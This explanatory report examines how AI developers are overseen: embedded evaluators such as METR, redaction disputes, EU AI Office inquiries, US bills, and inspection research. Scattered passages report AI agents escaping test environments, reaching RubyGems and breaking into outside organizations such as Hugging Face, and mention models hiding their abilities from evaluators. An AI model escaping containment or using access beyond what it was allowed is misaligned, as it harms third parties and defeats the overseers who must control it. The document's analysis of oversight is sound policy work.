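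Companies also fear that embedded evaluators will take secrets to competitors, according to Reuters. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban must apply to individuals, not whole organizations. Observers would be a bigger problem than a ban, because employees may be less willing to describe an ignored alert while a colleague from another department takes notes.

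Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026), for example, sorts confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR still had two notable security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but the incidents show that companies have reason to worry about leaks.

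Companies have good reason to withhold details that could be misused, such as an exact description of how to get past a monitor, which an attacker or even an AI agent might read. This risk usually justifies a delay or a less detailed account, because the company can fix the weakness and then let the evaluator publish, but it doesn't justify hiding that the weakness existed.

The hard cases involve facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of danger. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The overlap was probably at its worst in METR's November study, because the pace of a company's research is both its main commercial advantage and the risk METR was investigating.

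The overlap should be much smaller for a company's claims about its oversight. A rival could not build a better model by learning that a monitor covered 80% of agent activity, or that staff closed a tenth of the monitor's alerts without reading them. These figures could embarrass the company, but that is not a good reason to redact them. A company that removed most of the evidence from a report on its monitoring would need a much better explanation than the one Anthropic gave in November.

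### Who should decide what the public sees?

The easiest remedy is to make evaluators disclose every redaction, as METR largely did in November. This needs no new law, and a company that cuts too much will look as if it has something to hide. An evaluator could also say whether each redacted passage made the company look better or worse. But a company that doesn't mind looking secretive can still hide the evidence.

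A government body could instead receive the full text, read the trade secrets without publishing them, and might be able to act on what it found. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's complete report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had already written a private report for each company, so a regulator could have asked for those without commissioning new work. Signatories of the EU's code of practice give the AI Office fuller risk reports than the public gets, but the Illinois audit bill, as MS Law Group described it, would have given regulators a redacted version.

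This remedy also has a drawback. At present a company can show METR something alarming and know that it will probably stay private. If everything an evaluator saw went straight to a regulator, companies would share less wherever they had a choice. The remedy would work best where the law also required companies to give evaluators access.

The third option is a neutral arbiter with the power to settle disputes. Courts do something similar when a judge reads a disputed document in private before deciding whether the other side may see it. The arbiter could read the passage, hear why the company wants it removed and why the evaluator wants it published, and then rule that it be published in full, summarized or left out. Often a summary would be enough. In the dispute over Anthropic's August report, for example, rivals would have learned almost nothing more from METR's suggested wording, "roughly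 two", than they already had from "not yet by a factor of 2".

An arbiter would need to have technical knowledge, have no financial ties to the developers, and be able to decide within days. Such people are scarce, for the same reasons auditors are. The company would also have to agree by contract to follow the rulings, unless a law required it to.

These remedies work well together because they address different problems. With disclosure, readers know that something is missing, a regulator can act on facts that should stay secret, and an arbiter can stop a company from calling an embarrassing fact a secret. None of them would have revealed that a company had dropped out of the *Frontier Risk Report* halfway through. METR could fix that by naming the participants on the first day, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

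## The view that government inspectors should do the checking

Every outside evaluator now working inside an AI company is there with the company's agreement, and the company can quietly withdraw from the assessment. Supporters of government inspection think this is a flaw, because a company most wants evaluators to leave when they have found something serious. Only a state can make a company let inspectors in, keep them there against the company's wishes, and punish staff who lie to them or destroy records.

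Anthropic was free not to answer when Representative Greg Casar asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. An inspector could have demanded an answer and the supporting logs. The state can also act on what it learns, as Gujarat's regulator did when it cut off electricity to polluting plants. A private auditor of an AI company can publish damaging findings but can't stop the release of a model.

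### How bank examiners work

Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work full time inside the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, employs teams of these examiners. Federal law lets an examiner look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. When examiners find a serious weakness, the agency can order the bank to correct it, fine the bank or remove the executives responsible.

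Most of this work is secret. The public sees formal orders, but the examiners' reports and the rating they give each bank belong to the agency, and even the bank isn't allowed to publish them. Banks therefore have less reason to worry that embarrassing records will leak, but their customers have to trust that the supervision is good without being able to check.

People who work together for years may also become reluctant to criticize one another. The OCC therefore moves the head of a resident team to another bank after about five years. A senior examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined.

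| | Resident bank examiners | METR's staff inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | The law requires the bank to admit them | Anthropic agreed to admit them |
| Who can send them away | Only their own agency | Anthropic |
| If the company refuses a request | The agency can impose penalties | METR can do little except report the refusal |
| If they find a serious problem | The agency can order the bank to fix it | METR can publish its view |
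| What the public can read | Formal orders and little else | A full report, minus Anthropic's redactions |

METR falls short of a bank supervisor mainly in authority. Its readers learn more than a bank's customers do, so a government that copied bank supervision exactly would give outsiders stronger protection but less information.

Resident examiners can also miss a great deal. About 65 OCC examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in early 2012, while traders in its London office built up positions that lost the bank more than $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left important figures out of its reports to the OCC. The examiners had legal power to see everything, but they relied on what the bank chose to send and did not notice the gaps. The OCC had also tolerated the bank's resistance to some of its requests.

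### The EU's first inquiries

The European Commission has the strongest inspection powers over AI developers so far. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough, the office can evaluate a model itself. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

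A regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the technical means of access a provider must give, how independent experts are chosen, and a company's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings. The AI Office can test a model and ask for logs, but the AI Act's articles on models do not let officials enter a developer's offices, so it can't station staff inside a company as the OCC does.

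*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the first formal requests, sent to more than 30 providers, for information on how they secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report the incident, although the Act required it to.

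OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins at outside organizations. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The power to make such requests is the advantage supporters of inspection have in mind, since a journalist or private evaluator who found the documents inadequate could only have complained.

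The inquiries have not gone much further. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organizations.

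### Does the law reach models in testing?

The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. However, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Neither company meant to test in the real world, but the agents reached other people's computers.

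The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they never release it. People familiar with the Commission's inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

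The duty to report incidents is uncertain too. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover similar incidents in future.

The Commission's broad reading would make the Act much more useful, because the worst known failures of 2026 happened inside companies. Under the narrow reading, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments beyond the inspectors' reach and face inspection only once it had a finished product. But a court may not accept the broad reading, and the first formal case may have to settle the question.

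Even if the powers apply, withdrawing a model from sale may be the wrong remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggests regulators could instead require specific measures, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problem. An inspector could easily check whether the model still had internet access.

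### Two American proposals

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of the US Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is closer to bank supervision than anything in the EU's rules. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, the draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

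Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give officials a lot of leverage, because the company would lose money every week it failed to produce the evidence they wanted. An inspector who arrives after release has to persuade the company to interrupt a product that already makes money. But approval before release would come too late for failures during internal testing, such as OpenAI's. Evaluators inside the company could see those failures, so the two bills would work better together than either alone.

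Like Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, both bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Congress has not passed either bill.

### Do inspections change what companies do?

Some of the best evidence for government inspection comes from workplace safety. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales or employment.

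"Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss" counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the logs that employers keep for safety inspectors. As Levine (2012) told Congress in testimony of the same title, inspectors often find these logs incomplete and make employers improve them. Recorded injuries can therefore rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. Incident counts at an AI developer could rise after an inspection for the same reason.

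The study was not quite an experiment, because the researchers didn't have the full list from which the agency had drawn its workplaces and had to find matching firms themselves. Some of those firms may have been on the list but never inspected. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the causal evidence as moderate, though injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

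A later study by the same researchers used a true lottery, which the federal safety agency ran among 13,251 dangerous workplaces. Serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces chosen, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The result just missed statistical significance, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The estimate is probably low, because a fifth of the chosen workplaces never had an inspection, while about a quarter of those not chosen had one within three years. Inspections seem to reduce injuries, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

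### Which places to inspect

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who also ran the Gujarat audit experiment, tested inspections by the state's own officials. They worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, but inspectors still chose where to make their ordinary visits. The plants only slightly increased their compliance with pollution rules.

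The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When the regulator used its own judgement, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra visits therefore went mostly to plants with less to find. Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the regulator chose its targets and fitted it to the experiment's results. In the model, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the weak effect of the random visits is an experimental result.

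California's inspections were also random, but the agency drew only from dangerous industries, and the comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection. Many of the chosen workplaces probably had obvious hazards that nobody had recently pointed out. Targeting may not explain the whole contrast, because injuries and pollution are different problems and the two agencies had different penalties. But *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reached a similar conclusion within the federal programme alone. It estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, and that inspections could have prevented up to twice as many if the agency had picked the workplaces where they would help most.

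Inspectors should still sometimes choose sites at random. Gujarat's regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. An agency that inspects only where it expects problems will miss problems elsewhere. Random visits also let researchers measure whether inspections work, as they did in California.

AI regulators would face the targeting problem with both developers and deployers. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could inspect all of them but would have to choose where to look inside each one. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, would have steered inspectors away from the contractor platforms. Inspectors could spend most of their time on the systems that look most dangerous and choose their remaining inspections at random from a complete list of places where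 the company's models run. Deployers are far more numerous, and a new regulator would know almost nothing about which of them neglect human review. It would need more random checks until it learned what the bad cases have in common.

Inspectors also need clear rules to enforce. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, studied 14 kinds of citation that American nursing homes can receive for breaking quality standards. Some led to lasting improvements, but citations with vaguer criteria and lower financial penalties had little effect. Inspectors of AI organizations would likewise probably achieve more by enforcing a rule that staff must review every serious alert within a day than by enforcing a duty to monitor "adequately".

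Chen and Dillender also found that inspectors' ratings can be informative even though nursing homes behave better than usual during the visit. Going to a home with an above-average rating reduced a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. Inspections may therefore help a customer decide which of two AI companies is safer, even if they don't show how safe either is on an ordinary day.

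### New York City's hiring law

New York City already has a law of this kind for one use of AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has banned employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless someone independent has checked the tool for bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

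The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to applicants. The students couldn't tell whether employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole or most important factor in the decision, or overrides other conclusions. An employer that publishes nothing may be ignoring the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover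 its tool.

A public official could have asked the employers which it was, but the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found in a December 2025 review that the department had done this badly. The department identified one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible ones among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Both were applying the same law, so the difference came from how carefully each side looked and how it read the rules.

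The department also depended on complaints and received only two in two years. The auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, and the city routed only three correctly. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), points out that applicants often didn't know an employer was using AI, so they had little to complain about. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and predicts that the criticism will bring stricter checks.

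Under New York's law, as in the EU's dispute over testing, a company can say that the law doesn't cover what it is doing, and outsiders can't contest this until someone with legal power examines the facts. New York at least had a second public body, the Comptroller, to check the first. The Comptroller's review worked much like a backcheck in Gujarat, and without it the city's figure of one problem among 32 companies would have looked reassuring.

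### Objections to government inspection

Critics doubt that governments have enough people who understand the technology. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the Office who works on AI safety. METR employs about as many people, and the Office has to deal with more than 30 providers.

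Governments can get some of the expertise they need by borrowing experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60, whose specialities include frontier AI and technical auditing. In October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of models, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Most panel members have other jobs, so they can't replace full-time inspectors. But much of the checking needs patience more than rare technical skill. An inspector who can't train a model can still find out whether staff opened the alerts they were supposed to review. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities is much harder, and governments will struggle to match the salaries of people who can do it.

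Capture by industry is a more serious danger. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator, received between 12% and 15% of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual, so its senior officials had reason to keep the bank happy. A Senate investigation found that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the agency failed to make the bank correct them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

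Congress could avoid that mistake by not letting AI companies choose their regulator and by paying the inspectors from general taxation. Banking's practice of rotating inspectors between companies would be harder to copy, because there are so few leading AI developers that an inspector would soon have worked at all of them and learned each one's secrets. Strict confidentiality rules with criminal penalties would help more than keeping each inspector at one company permanently.

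Inspectors also answer to politicians. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies, and both companies under inquiry in Brussels are American. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Commission must give the AI Office political backing as well as resources. In Washington, a regulator inside the Commerce Department would report to a secretary whom the president can dismiss. No legal design fully prevents political pressure, but a law could require a minimum number of inspections and have a separate public body review them, so that a government that went easy on a favoured company would have to do so in view of others. Private auditors could add another check, since a minister can't dismiss them.

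Governments can also be slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the Commission sent its requests in October but had still not opened a formal investigation by early December. Bank supervisors have sometimes been no quicker, even when in close contact with the banks they oversee. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

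Private evaluators can be slow too, as METR was in reviewing Anthropic's August report. Much of the delay in Brussels comes from requesting documents from a distance. An inspector stationed at OpenAI could have read the 27 June alert the day it arrived and, with the right powers, stopped the test. But OpenAI's own staff had let the test continue, and an inspector might have agreed with them.

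## Does it matter whether an inspection can be predicted?

An inspector who doesn't work inside an organization full time has to decide when to visit. Most regulators don't announce the date, so that nobody can tidy up first. This is called an *unannounced inspection*, but the organization may still guess roughly when it will happen. If the law requires a visit every year and the last one was eleven months ago, the next is probably close. An *unpredictable inspection* is an unannounced one whose date the organization can't work out from past visits or a fixed schedule.

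Many official inspections are unannounced but fairly predictable. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) studied nine American inspection programmes, including those for mines, public housing, drug manufacturers and New York City's restaurants. In every programme, the time since the last inspection was a good predictor of whether the next would come soon.

### When surprise changes behaviour

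An organization that cares only about costs will comply with a rule in a given week if the expected penalty for breaking it is more than the savings. The expected penalty is the chance of an inspection that week multiplied by the penalty for failing, which includes lost customers and bad publicity as well as fines. If the inspector would notice only half of all violations, the expected penalty halves.

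For example, suppose the penalty is 100 and inspectors come once a year on average. One organization saves 1 for every week it neglects the rule, and another saves 3. If an inspection is equally likely every week, the chance in any given week is 1 in 52, and the expected penalty for neglecting the rule is about 1.9 a week, so the organization that saves 1 complies all year and the one that saves 3 never does.

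Now suppose the regulator announces the date of the inspection. Both organizations face a certain penalty of 100 if they break the rule that week and no risk in any other week, so both comply for that week and neglect the rule for the other 51.

Surprise inspections make the first organization comply much more and the second slightly less. They help only when the threat of a penalty is strong enough to secure compliance even after the regulator has spread it over the whole year. Doubling the penalty or the number of visits would raise the expected penalty to about 3.8 a week, which would make the second organization comply all year too.

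A secret date isn't enough to keep the chance of a visit constant. If the law guaranteed exactly one visit per calendar year, an organization that had its visit in March could relax until January. To keep the chance at 1.9% every week, the regulator has to accept that some organizations will have two visits close together and about 13% of all organizations will go two years without any. Many regulators would find such a gap hard to defend after an accident.

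### When a regulator should announce its plans

The case for predictability is strongest when inspectors are scarce. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares students facing an important exam with drivers deciding whether to speed. If there are so few police that drivers who don't know their locations will speed everywhere, announcing the locations at least slows traffic there. By the same logic, students who find learning very hard may give up if the exam could cover anything, but will learn something if they know exactly what it requires.

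A regulator with too few inspectors can also concentrate them. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) that police can sometimes do best with intermittent periods of heavy surveillance, and they found support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

In the earlier example, 100 organizations each save 3 a week by neglecting a rule, and the regulator can make 100 visits a year. If it spreads random visits evenly, nobody complies. If it announces one date for each organization, each complies for a week, which makes 100 weeks of compliance. But the regulator could instead draw 50 organizations by lot, tell them they were picked, and make all its visits there on random dates. Each of the 50 would face an expected penalty of about 3.8 a week, more than the 3 it saves, so it would comply all year, for a total of 2,600 weeks. The other 50 would not comply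 until a later draw picked them.

The public also learns from inspections how good an organization is, and random timing is less suited to this because a visit may come a week after the last one, when there is little new to learn. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a company whose income depends on its reputation and whose quality changes over time with its effort. Random visits at a constant rate give the company the strongest incentive for the money spent on inspections, while regular visits give the regulator the most useful information. A regulator that wants both should leave a company alone for a fixed period after each visit, then inspect some companies immediately and the rest at random times. Varas and colleagues compare this with teaching, where surprise quizzes suit material that students can cram the night before and scheduled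 exams suit material that takes months to learn.

The best timing also depends on what neglect leads to. A company that skimps on safety may have a disaster before a distant scheduled inspection, so that inspection worries it less than a random visit that could come next week. By contrast, an inventor who slacks off takes longer to finish and is more likely to still be working when a scheduled review happens. Overseeing AI systems mostly means preventing failures, which favours random visits.

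Scheduled inspections may work better if organizations also have to report their own violations. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, found that a regulator could then get the most compliance by inspecting regularly and suspending inspections while an organization admits to having a problem, which gives the organization a reason to admit it. California's AI law requires developers to report serious incidents, but it sets up no regular inspections that the state could suspend in return.

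### What nursing homes do between visits

The effect of surprise is hard to measure because regulators usually see compliance only when they inspect. American nursing homes are an exception. They submit daily payroll records, and Medicare tracks when patients die, so Gandhi and colleagues could study what happened in the weeks when no inspector came.

Federal law requires an unannounced inspection of each nursing home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Gandhi and colleagues built a single index of effort from several measures of care, mostly staffing hours but also the use of antipsychotic drugs and physical restraints.

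After an inspection, effort fell slowly but stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks, when inspectors may return to check that the home has fixed its problems. Effort was then low and flat until around week 35, when it began to rise along with the chance of a new inspection. The share of patients who survived the next four weeks dipped and recovered in the same way.

Patients' expected survival, judged from their health before admission, hardly changed over the cycle, so the worse survival in the quiet months probably reflects a change in care rather than sicker patients. Homes also increased their effort sooner in states with shorter gaps between inspections, as they would if they were anticipating the next one. For-profit homes responded more strongly than the others.

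Gandhi and colleagues then built a model of how homes decide how much effort to make, fitted it to these patterns, and simulated different inspection schedules with the same number of visits.

| Timing of visits | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections |
|---|---|
| Same date in every cycle | 771 |
| Current timing | 886 |
| Equally likely in every week | 978 |

Unpredictable timing would save 92 more lives a year than the current system. Getting the same benefit from the current schedule would take about 10% more inspections. With unpredictable timing, the regulator would have 2.7% less information about the homes' quality in an average week, because some homes would go longer without a visit, but that loss seems small compared with the benefit. Increasing inspections by 25% would save about 247 extra lives a year if homes couldn't predict them, compared with 226 on the current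 schedule.

These savings come from a simulation, and no state has tried the unpredictable schedule. The estimates also assume that behaviour in the weeks when inspectors may return would stay the same. But the cycle in effort is in the data, and it explains the result. Unlike the organizations in the simple example, real nursing homes don't switch between full compliance and none. A small risk of inspection produces a good part of the effort that a large risk would, so a modest risk all year is better than a large risk for a few months.

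### Clean air one day in six

Nursing homes have to guess when inspectors will come, but some American counties know exactly which days the government will measure their air. Many particle pollution monitors run only one day in six, because daily monitoring costs about twice as much. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the monitoring schedule for the coming year.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle pollution around air monitors that ran one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% lower on the days the monitors ran than on the other five, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap did not appear around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared where a one-in-six-day monitor had shut down. The weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the obvious explanation.

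The average is small because most counties had little reason to act most of the time. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and there was almost no gap when its recent air had been good. The readings were therefore most misleading for the counties a regulator most needed to watch.

Local governments seem to have helped. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less or otherwise cut pollution on days when the monitors were running. The air really was cleaner on those days, so nobody had to tamper with a monitor or report a false number.

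### A few minutes' warning in a restaurant

Even very short notice can help the people being inspected if the violation is easy to fix. Food inspectors in Los Angeles County don't announce their visits, but they sometimes check more than one restaurant in the same hotel or food court on the same day. Once the first inspection starts, staff at the other restaurants can tell that they may be next.

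In *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, Makofske (2018) used 9,545 inspections to compare the same establishments on days when they had the only inspection at their site and days when there were several, so that kitchens inspected later could be forewarned. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when an establishment had the only inspection. This probably understates the effect of surprise, because the records didn't show which kitchen was inspected first on days with several inspections, so the forewarned group included some kitchens that had no warning.

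Las Vegas records when each inspection starts, which shows the order in which restaurants were inspected during a visit. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) covers 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants in casinos, hotels and shopping malls. Restaurants received 21% more penalty points when they were inspected first in a visit than when they were inspected later. They also received 31% more citations for critical violations, which relate directly to food poisoning and injury. The difference was concentrated in problems that staff could fix quickly. Makofske found no clear difference in hazards that force a restaurant to close at once, such as an interruption to its water supply, but these were also rare.

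The pandemic produced a more extreme case in Maricopa County, Arizona. From May 2020, inspectors checked the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video calls booked in advance. Most other kitchens still got surprise visits in person. Inspectors can miss things on a video call, so *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) focuses on five violations that they test for in both video and in-person inspections. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these violations by video, and the drop reversed completely when they went back in person.

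The video inspections found 41% fewer violations overall. The next in-person visits found 28% more than the pre-pandemic average, which suggests that the kitchens had become worse and that the booked calls had done more than hide existing problems. Once staff knew they would always get notice, they had less reason to follow the rules on other days.

### Predictable places

People can learn where inspectors look as well as when. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, using checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, the trial covered 183 police stations in 11 districts. Some stations always put their checkpoint at the best location, and others moved it between three locations. The moving checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths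 by 25%, while the fixed ones, which drivers had learned to avoid, had no significant effect.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial of inspections of vendors in Chile who were selling fish illegally. People posing as customers visited every day to check what the vendors really sold. Inspections worked less well when they followed a predictable schedule. Very frequent inspections also worked less well, because they gave vendors more chances to learn how the inspectors worked and how to avoid a fine. Adding visits therefore does not always help if they all follow the same pattern.

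### The Danish hospitals where surprise made no difference

The most direct test of unannounced inspections, a randomized trial in Danish hospitals, found no benefit. Denmark inspected its hospitals for accreditation (official confirmation that they meet a set of standards) and had always told them the dates in advance. Doctors complained that preparing for the visits took time away from patients, so the accreditation agency considered switching to unannounced visits, which the trial then tested.

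Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, recruited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals. All of them received a date for a meeting at which inspectors would report their findings to managers, and could assume the inspection would take place in the two days before it. The inspectors came then to 11 hospitals and about three months earlier to the other 12.

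A doctor and a nurse spent two days checking each hospital against 113 indicators. Across 16,202 measurements, the hospitals with unannounced visits fully met the standard 0.6 percentage points less often than the others, which was not a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points less often to 1.3 points more often). There was also no significant difference on the standards most important to patient safety.

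The trial deserves a lot of weight because the researchers assigned the hospitals, dates and inspectors at random, which avoids most of the doubts about the restaurant studies. They had expected unannounced visits to raise the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and the results rule out an increase that large.

The results don't rule out a smaller effect. Hospitals with announced visits fell short on only about 3.5% of measurements, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points would mean about a sixth more failures, close to the increase in penalty points in Las Vegas. With 23 hospitals, the researchers couldn't distinguish that difference from no effect.

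The hospitals also had little to gain from preparing, because the researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or count them towards accreditation. The penalty in the simple rule was therefore close to zero, and an organization that faces no penalty has no reason to behave differently on a known date. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers with announced visits had no formal incentive to prepare and may have chosen not to. They found no proof that managers made this choice, and they note that politicians were keenly interested in accreditation results.

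Another explanation is that Danish public hospitals do little to look better for inspectors, even when the results have consequences. The trial can't separate the two explanations. Ehlers and colleagues mention only one earlier comparison, an Australian pilot study, which suggested that more organizations would fail if inspectors came at short notice. A second Danish trial in which the inspection results were made public would settle much of the question.

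For now, the Danish result is a good reason not to assume that surprise inspections always reveal hidden problems. It fits the other evidence, since Zou also found almost no gap in counties that were not at risk of exceeding the limit.

### Which checks on AI can a company see coming?

AI developers can predict most of the checks they face today. A developer chooses when to release a model, so it knows when outsiders will run their pre-release tests. Illinois will require annual audits. Some evaluators propose extra reviews after important events, such as a serious incident or a decision to give AI agents more tools. But the developer usually learns of the event first and has to tell the evaluators about it.

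*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares unannounced visits with reviews held on a fixed schedule or only when the developer agrees. It warns that a developer on a fixed schedule could use the time before a review to select documents or influence how staff behave. If reviews require the developer's agreement, it may invite evaluators when it expects a good result. METR's first visit to test Anthropic's monitoring, in March 2026, was a one-off review by agreement. One METR employee worked at Anthropic for three weeks, with only a tentative plan to return.

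Charnock and colleagues would prefer evaluators to have continuous access rather than make visits, and think this is probably already justified for AI because developers' systems change so quickly. If evaluators are in the building every week, the company has no date to prepare for. In the United States, each nuclear power station has at least two resident inspectors, and animals can't be slaughtered for human food unless a federal meat inspector is present.

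Predictability still matters when evaluators have continuous access, because a few people can't watch everything a large developer does. If METR's six people at Anthropic always looked at the same coding agents, staff who ran other systems would have little reason to worry about being checked. Evaluators could prevent this by choosing some systems at random, as government inspectors could.

Developers and evaluators could also combine scheduled and random checks, much as Varas and colleagues recommend. A test just before release gives customers up-to-date information when they need it. Random checks between releases give the developer a reason to keep its safeguards running. But a long break after each check would be a mistake, since a developer can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon.

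### Is the threat strong enough?

Random inspections will do little to deter neglect if the penalty for failing one is too small. Suppose a developer's team for reviewing alerts costs $1.5 million a year, or about $29,000 a week, and the developer could save that money by ignoring the alerts. An inspector comes once a year on a random date, always notices the neglect, and can impose a fine of $1 million, the most that California can seek for one violation of its AI law. The expected fine for each week of neglect is about $19,000, which is less than the $29,000 saved, so a developer that cared only about money would ignore the alerts and pay the fine when caught.

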